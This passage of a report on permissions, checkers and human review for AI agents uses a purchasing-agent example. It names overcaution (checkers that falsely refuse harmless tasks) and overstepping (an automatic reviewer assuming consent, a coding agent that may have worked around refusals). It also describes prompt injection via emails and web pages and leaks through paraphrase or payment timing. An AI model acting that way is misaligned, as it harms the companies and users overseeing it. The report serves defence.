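On the first two sets, FAVA allowed three of 72 harmless cases. A program that refused everything would have scored 92.6% on OctoBench, where FAVA scored 90.8%, and 84.4% on OpenAgentSafety, the same as FAVA. FAVA's perfect score on recorded runs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the benchmark supplied the evidence of each violation.

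The false refusals come mainly from the language model's labels, not from the solver. Even when the solver finds no violation, FAVA blocks the action if the model has described the task as sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous. The model also applies labels too freely. In one case, a user asked for an apology that quoted an offensive remark, and FAVA treated the quotation as new abuse. In another, FAVA wrongly allowed an action because the model overlooked a project's rules about tests, and the solver can only enforce rules that are in the graph.

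### PAuth and the operations a task implies

The checks so far mostly depend on where data came from. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system that starts from what the user asked for and authorises only the operations the task requires. An ordinary permission to transfer money doesn't specify the amount or recipient, and often nobody can specify the amount in advance because it depends on something the agent has yet to look up.

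Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the text of the task, and each bank receives it. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary software then extracts the part of the program that determines which calls the bank should expect. Chase should expect one transfer to the Citi account, for a quarter of the balance, and only if the balance is over $1,000.

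Citi returns a balance of $1,200 in a signed envelope, a record that states the value and how Citi obtained it. When the agent asks Chase to transfer $300, Chase verifies the signature, confirms that $1,200 is over the limit and does the division itself. If the agent had asked for $301 or named another recipient, Chase would have asked the user. The agent can't forge an envelope because it doesn't have Citi's signing key.

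The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. A fixed permission for the tool would have allowed every call that changed only the amount or recipient. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without extra questions, and the other 29 required the user's approval for at least one call. After the researchers made the wording explicit, all 100 ran without extra questions. Without PAuth, users who wanted the same assurance would have to check every call, and 26 of the tasks needed at least five calls.

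PAuth would suit an instruction such as "pay invoice 417 if the duplicate check finds no earlier payment", but not "deal with this morning's supplier emails", because the right calls for the second depend on text that nobody has read yet. For values that come from such text, PAuth uses a placeholder that matches nothing, so any call that uses one always goes to the user. The agent can read the text first and propose a more specific task, but then the user has to notice if a hidden instruction has changed the proposal.

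The system also depends on each service's model translating the task correctly. Sharma and colleagues argue that a wrong translation would permit a theft only if it happened to match the thief's account and amount, so it would usually cause an extra question instead. Two of the researchers inspected the results for all 100 tasks and found no errors. Every participating service also sees the full text of the task, which may be more than the company wants its bank to know.

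### Routes that the checker does not see

A checker can stop only the calls that pass through it. FORGE covers tool calls and common ways of making web requests, but not a program that opens a network connection by other means. It also doesn't check the agent's final answer to the user. In the AgentDojo tests with the reminder, every attack that still took effect under FORGE made the agent recommend the attacker's hotel in that answer.

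Most of ChainCaps' remaining failures involved a command line. An agent could write confidential data into a script and run it later, or pass data between commands, without the checker detecting the connection. Jiang and colleagues limit their guarantee to visible movements of data between tools with trustworthy manifests, so it doesn't cover a tool that secretly sends data elsewhere.

The purchasing company still needs an accurate inventory, because a checker would have missed the leak through the supplier portal until somebody reported it. Labels must also stay with stored data, or the agent could save an outsider's words in one session and treat them as trustworthy in the next.

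Checkers that look for copied text can miss paraphrases. An agent that has read a total of $2,140,000 might write "a little over two million", which contains none of the original digits. Labelling everything the agent writes after reading the accounts avoids this problem, but it also labels replies that reveal nothing.

Even that rule misses information that an outsider can infer from what the agent does. Suppose a genuine supplier hides an instruction in an email, telling the agent to draft the payment of the supplier's bill today if the company owes more than a million dollars in total, and next week if it doesn't. The agent reads the accounts and follows the instruction. It is permitted to draft the payment, the company really owes the money, and an employee releases the payment as usual. The supplier can then tell from when the money arrives whether the company owes more than a million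 dollars, although no figure from the accounts has left the company.

### Accumulating and removing labels

The longer a session lasts, the more labels the agent's context collects. After reading one email and one page of the accounts, the purchasing agent can't write to any supplier for the rest of the session. ChainCaps wrongly refused 45% of a set of difficult but harmless tasks when budgets accumulated from one task to the next. Clearing the context budget between tasks reduced this to 20%. Clearing the budget is safe only if the model's context is cleared too, because otherwise the model could still use what it read earlier.

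The alternative is to remove a label, but an agent must not be able to do this on its own. Otherwise, a hidden instruction could make it remove the label before sending the data. ChainCaps requires a signed, single-use token that is valid only for one particular call and for data with one particular history. For example, an employee could check where the contents of a reply about a payment date came from, then issue a token for that reply. FAVA removes a label only when data passes through a transformation that the company has listed as trustworthy, such as a program that deletes confidential passages. Summarizing the data with a language model doesn't remove the label.

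Such programs also make mistakes. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates the resulting risk for an agent that redacts one file, merges it with a second and sends the result to an outsider. The first file has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, the second has a 20% chance, and the redaction program fails 10% of the time.

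If these events are independent, the first file is still sensitive after redaction with probability 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The chance that the merged file is sensitive is then 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2, or 27.2%. But the program may fail only on files that contain sensitive data, which raises the 9% to 10%. In the worst case, the two files are also never sensitive at the same time, so the risks add up to 30%. A company that refused to send anything with a risk of 30% or more would send the merged file if it assumed independence, but not if it assumed the worst case.

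Errors in repeated checks can be related too. If a redaction program fails 10% of the time, running it twice on the same file would reduce the failure rate to 1% only if the two runs failed independently. A program that overlooks an account number the first time will probably overlook it again, in which case the failure rate stays close to 10%.

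## Reviewing a whole permission set or plan

Software can apply a company's rules, but a person at the company has to decide which outcomes to forbid and whether a grant that saves 17 hours a week is worth the remaining risk. The company can show that person the whole permission set, the whole plan, or everything that led up to a call.

### Sets, plans and accumulated consequences

A set review covers all the agent's permissions, while a plan review covers the actions it intends to take for one task. A company can also keep the ordinary approval prompt before an individual call and add a description of what the call would do when combined with earlier steps.

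| Type of review | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Set review | An agent with VENDOR and PAY could pay a vendor that it invented | What the agent will read, and in what order |
| Plan review | The agent intends to release a payment without running the duplicate check | Instructions in emails that nobody has opened, and steps that the agent adds later |
| Prompt with accumulated consequences | The attached spreadsheet contains figures from the accounts | What the agent will do with its other permissions after this call |

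Set review covers months of work with one decision, so the reviewer has to consider everything the agent might do. It is therefore the strictest of the three and, like any fixed grant, rules out some harmless sessions.

A plan is more specific than a permission set. If the purchasing agent proposes to look up a bill, draft the payment and release it, a reviewer can see that CHECK is missing. But nobody can plan an open-ended task, such as answering the morning's supplier emails, in such detail. Approving a plan also achieves little unless software holds the agent to it. Zhu and Wang's checker does this by comparing each change of plan with the task the user approved.

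A prompt that shows the accumulated consequences of an agent's actions appears late, after the agent has read the data and written the file. The reviewer can then judge the actual file and recipient rather than hypothetical ones. But somebody has to be available to answer every such prompt.

### A review sheet for the purchasing agent

Someone reviewing a whole permission set needs a document short enough to read. This sheet covers the best single grant for the purchasing agent. The 90-day figure is only an example.

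| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay invoices that employees have entered, and write to suppliers about those payments |
| Granted set | LEDGER, SEND, DRAFT, CHECK and PAY, which save 17 hours a week. Nobody can undo a sent email or a released payment |
| Refused items and why | MAIL: a stranger's email could trigger a payment, or make the agent send out the accounts. VENDOR: the agent could create a vendor that does not exist and pay it |
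| Safeguards | The payment software releases money only after CHECK has cleared the same invoice. Employees enter all invoices and create all vendor records |
| Nearest unsafe addition | One permission away: MAIL or VENDOR. Any new tool that reads outsiders' text would be as dangerous as MAIL |
| Assumptions | Suppliers cannot write text that appears in the accounts (checked by the head of accounts). The agent cannot write the payment reference (checked by the payments administrator) |
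| Expiry | All five permissions end together after 90 days, or sooner if anybody adds or changes a tool |

A program can fill in much of this. The closure algorithm finds the reasons for each refusal, and its counters show which single additions would complete an unsafe set. The list of requirements supplies the link between PAY and CHECK. People have to write the purpose and confirm the assumptions.

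The assumptions deserve the most attention, because the program takes them as true. For example, the grant on the sheet is unsafe if suppliers' invoice descriptions appear in the accounts. An administrator may not know whether they do, but the head of accounts can find out by opening a few invoices. Each assumption should therefore be listed with the name of someone who has checked it.

The reviewer can use the purpose to find permissions that are too broad. This agent needs to write to suppliers that the company already pays, but SEND lets it email anyone. The reviewer could ask for a version that can email only the addresses on vendor records. Then an outsider who managed to steer the agent couldn't make it send the accounts to an address of their choice.

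### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

The Cumulative Consent Ledger is an approval screen that shows accumulated consequences. It is the fourth of the screens that Hossain and colleagues tested with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in all.

In the auditor example, the top of the ledger shows the user's original instruction to send summary totals only. The exact file and recipient appear below it, taken from a monitor's records rather than the agent's description. The screen also shows a short statement above the buttons that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement. The screen does not label the request a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the instruction.

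The third screen contained the same facts as the ledger but listed events in the order they happened. Comparing the two therefore separates the benefit of the ledger's arrangement from the benefit of having the facts.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
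| Description and exact arguments | 52 (43.3%) | 108 | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, instruction and log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the log, and by another 8.3 between the log and the ledger. Adjusted for differences between participants and scenarios, the second drop was 7.9 points. Its 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have been no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals.

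People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the ledger than with the log, an adjusted difference of 1.7 points, again with an interval that includes zero. The clearest gain was that the typical decision took about five seconds less with the ledger. Participants rated the two screens about equally demanding, and both far more demanding than the short description.

The ledger showed no benefit for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen. This is a serious gap because reviewers most need help with long chains. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed when data passes through several files, and that reviewers may need a diagram or a step-by-step explanation. But with only 30 requests per screen, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

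Everyone in the study saw correct statements, but in practice the monitor has to find the consequences itself. The researchers therefore tested it separately, without human reviewers. Of 120 violations, it flagged 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. It raised five false alarms on 120 harmless cases.

They then let the monitor block calls made by two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It blocked a call when it found a violation or lacked evidence.

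| Model | Attacked runs with unsafe effects (of 120), without and with blocking | Harmless runs completed (of 120), without and with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52, then 6 | 104, then 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58, then 7 | 110, then 106 |

Automatic blocking prevented most of the harm without asking anyone, but it depended on good records. When the researchers withheld some of the monitor's records, the share of harmless runs that finished fell to 76.7%. They suggest sending cases with insufficient evidence to a person, with a note of what is missing. They also want a study with deliberately wrong statements, because a confident mistake by the monitor could mislead a reviewer who would have noticed the problem in a plain log.

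### How often people approve

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had no task except reviewing requests, and half the requests were bad. At work, people review requests while trying to finish something else, and almost all the requests are harmless.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

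A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed each tester a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

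The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result to promote the automatic reviewer that replaces these prompts and that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the artificial setting alone does not easily explain the drop during a session.

Developers vary in how carefully they say they review permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than other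 requests.

Poor review also contributes to real damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that misused their access to files. Missing or inadequate user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information to judge. Some reports involved both problems. For example, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. People choose which accidents to report publicly, so these counts don't show how often review fails. Many of the reports also involved mistakes by the model or weak protection in the software around it.

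More review can reduce safety if it exhausts the reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum reliability of 20%. A program scored 125 actions for risk and sent the riskier ones to the reviewer. When it sent 64% of the 125 actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it sent all 125.

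The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it can't prove that they do, but it shows that an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one harmful request among many trivial ones. Someone posing as a supplier could send the purchasing office 100 harmless enquiries and then a fraudulent one. If each produced an approval prompt, the employee might approve the last one without reading it.

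### People as the source of intent

If people approve almost everything, a company might prefer to let a model decide. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that the company can't leave the decision entirely to a model. A model that judges whether an action serves the user's purpose has to infer that purpose from the user's request, which is often vague and may leave out information the model needs. For example, no model can work out from "chase up the late deliveries" whether a supplier may learn what the company pays the supplier's competitors. An attacker may also be able to deceive the judging model with the same text that deceived the agent. A rule such as "read only this folder" requires no inference about the user's purpose, because a person has stated exactly what the agent may do.

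Wang and colleagues also examined 21 commercial agent products in April 2026. Of these, 15 asked users to approve actions, 16 let them set the scope of the agent's access, and 14 let them write policies. None used the methods researchers had proposed for checking every action against the user's original request.

This last argument is the weakest. Companies may add approval prompts because they are easy to build, or because they shift responsibility to the user. The market has also changed since April. Claude Code's automatic reviewer, which Anthropic made the default for many customers in August, checks whether the user's messages authorise the action. It still applies rules written by people, and it goes back to asking the user after it refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

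The automatic reviewer's mistakes support the argument about missing information. In Anthropic's earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, it could take approval of one action as consent to a similar one later.

The company needs people to say what they want, but it can't rely on them to repeat it accurately dozens of times a day. It could instead have them write rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

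One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
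| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people with their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than with automatic review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

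The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When prompted, they usually agreed, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Writing the rules did not make people feel less in control, so they had no reason to notice that they were less well protected.

Some of the approved actions were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm the flight, which everyone with their own rules who saw the request allowed. Yan also recruited extra participants for this group after the first round, so the assignment was not fully random. Even so, the result is a warning for set review, because a reviewer who answers "ask me each time" for PAY is postponing the decision until they will probably be less attentive. That answer should be acceptable on the review sheet only if the reviewer also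 names who will check each payment and what they will check it against.

### Large bundles

One bad item is easier to miss when a reviewer sees permissions together in a long list. If the company put all seven purchasing permissions on one sheet, each line would look reasonable and the total of 23 hours would look attractive. To find the dangerous combinations unaided, a reviewer would have to check 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. For an assistant with 40 tools, there are 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. A program should do this search so the reviewer can concentrate on the purpose and the assumptions.

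Large bundles also encourage all-or-nothing consent. A manager who needs the agent to start on Monday may accept a permission they dislike because the only alternative is to refuse everything. The sheet should let them cross out single items and see which other items would be lost as a result.

| Item crossed out | Also lost | Hours left |
|---|---|---|
| LEDGER | DRAFT and PAY | 5 |
| SEND | Nothing | 12 |
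| DRAFT | PAY | 8 |
| CHECK | PAY | 11 |
| PAY | Nothing | 11 |

If the reviewer crosses out PAY, the program can suggest adding VENDOR, which is then safe and brings the total to 13 hours.

Smaller bundles are easier to read, but splitting a grant can hide the unsafe combinations that set review is meant to catch. Suppose one manager approves {MAIL, SEND} for correspondence and another approves {LEDGER, DRAFT, CHECK, PAY} for payments. Each bundle is safe on its own, but an agent that receives both holds two unsafe sets, {MAIL, LEDGER, SEND} and {MAIL, PAY}. The company can divide the reading between managers, but the program has to check all the permissions the agent will hold.

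The wording of a permission affects what a reviewer can notice. "Supplier communication" could mean MAIL, SEND or both, while "email anyone outside the company" makes the scope clear. Very broad categories may also make people indecisive. In Yan's experiment, a single rule covered both replying to an invitation and posting publicly that the user was travelling. Anyone who wanted to allow the reply but prevent the post could only choose "ask".

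People seem to engage more with plans than with single requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but not that they find more dangers in plans. A user may reject a plan because Claude misunderstood the task or because another approach would be quicker.

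The timing of plan review may matter too. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. For the purchasing agent, a natural point for review is after it drafts the payments and before it releases them.

None of these experiments compared a bundle of five permissions with one of 20, or two wordings of the same bundle. Until someone does, a company can test its own sheets by preparing several practice versions, adding one unsafe permission or false assumption to some of them, and counting how many reviewers find it. It should also count how often reviewers reject the sound versions, since a reviewer who rejects everything would also reject every faulty version.

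### Reviewing results before they take effect

For work that can wait, a person can review what the agent has done instead of what it intends to do. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can continue working with the changed files in the meantime. At the end, the user sees the net result, such as one file changed and two deleted, and keeps or discards it.

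The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of them. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, but they stayed in the separate area, where a user could still reject them, though the test doesn't show that a user would. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less.

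DRAFT already works like this. The agent can prepare a week's payments without asking anybody, and an employee can examine them as one list. Two bills from the same supplier for nearly the same amount are easier to notice in a list than in separate prompts, where each might look normal. The company could treat SEND the same way by holding emails in an outbox until the end of the day.

Discarding the agent's files can't remove a secret from the model's context once the model has read it, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. An employee reviewing a list of payments can also tire, so payments to new vendors or for unusual amounts should come first.

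### When a tool is added or changes

A set review applies only to the set that the reviewer saw. Suppose a month after approving the purchasing agent, the company wants to give it a tool that looks up exchange rates on public websites. An instruction on a web page could then steer the agent, which holds PAY, LEDGER and SEND. The company therefore has to run the closure on the whole new set and prepare a new sheet, even though it is adding only one tool that seems harmless.

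A grant can also become unsafe without anyone adding a permission. If the supplier of the accounting software changes LEDGER to return invoice descriptions as well as amounts, the agent starts to read text that outsiders wrote. This makes the grant unsafe, even though the five permissions keep the same names.

To catch such changes, the company can store a digital fingerprint of each tool's description and list of arguments, and suspend the grant when the fingerprint changes. Somebody then answers the inventory's five questions again for that tool. A trivial change, such as a corrected spelling mistake, needs no full review if the answers stay the same. The fingerprint can't detect a change in the tool's behaviour that leaves the description and arguments the same. If the company runs the software itself, it can fingerprint the program too, but for a remote service it has to rely on the provider's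 notices and occasional tests.

The new sheet should show the differences from the old one first. A reviewer who has already approved five permissions might only skim them the second time, so the sheet should list the new permission next to the combinations it creates, such as "Web pages + PAY: a page could trigger a payment."

### Revoking permissions

Before withdrawing a permission, an administrator should find out what relies on it. The list of requirements shows some of these dependencies. For example, PAY relies on CHECK, so a company that withdraws CHECK has to withdraw PAY first or at the same time.

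Some safeguards are tasks that people do, and these don't appear among the agent's permissions. The grant on the sheet is safe only because employees create the vendor records. If the company gave that job to another agent, it would remove a safeguard without changing any of the five permissions. The sheet therefore needs to list the employees' tasks, and their managers need to know that the agent depends on those tasks.

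Revoking a permission also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. An agent that loses MAIL may still have an outsider's instruction in its context or saved notes, so the company should end the session and check the notes before granting PAY. The company may also need to recheck payments the agent drafted earlier.

Refusing a permission may not stop the agent from pursuing the same result another way. A person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on. He could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusals. The researchers recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If an employee refuses to let the purchasing agent email a price list, the refusal should also cover publishing the list on the supplier portal.

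### Letting "always allow" expire

Many products let a user approve a call once or click "always allow", which grants a lasting permission. Suppose the purchasing agent asks to open one email from a supplier, and an employee clicks "always allow". This adds MAIL to a grant that already contains LEDGER, SEND and PAY, which completes two unsafe sets without any set review. Even allowing the call once would be risky, because the agent could still use PAY after reading the email. The software should run the closure before it offers either option.

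Wang and colleagues observe that each "always allow" widens an agent's access, and that the products they examined had no systematic way to narrow it again. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking the user. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores these broad rules, but they apply again when the user leaves that mode.

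Accumulated approvals are not a reliable record of what people want. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. A system that learned from an exhausted employee's clicks would keep allowing actions that the employee had approved without paying attention.

When a permission has an expiry date, someone has to decide whether to renew it. A permission for one task can expire when the task ends, and a lasting permission can expire after a fixed period. If the period is too short, renewals add to the prompts that people approve without reading. Renewing the whole set on one date lets the reviewer see every permission on one sheet instead of in separate requests. The agent's records can show which permissions it has used, though a safeguard may appear unused because the problem it prevents is rare.

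A permission should also never expire later than the safeguards it requires. If CHECK expired on Friday and PAY on the following Monday, the agent could pay bills all weekend without checking for duplicates. If the reviewer is on holiday when the sheet expires, the software should let the whole grant lapse, starting with PAY, and leave the payments to employees until somebody has read the new sheet.
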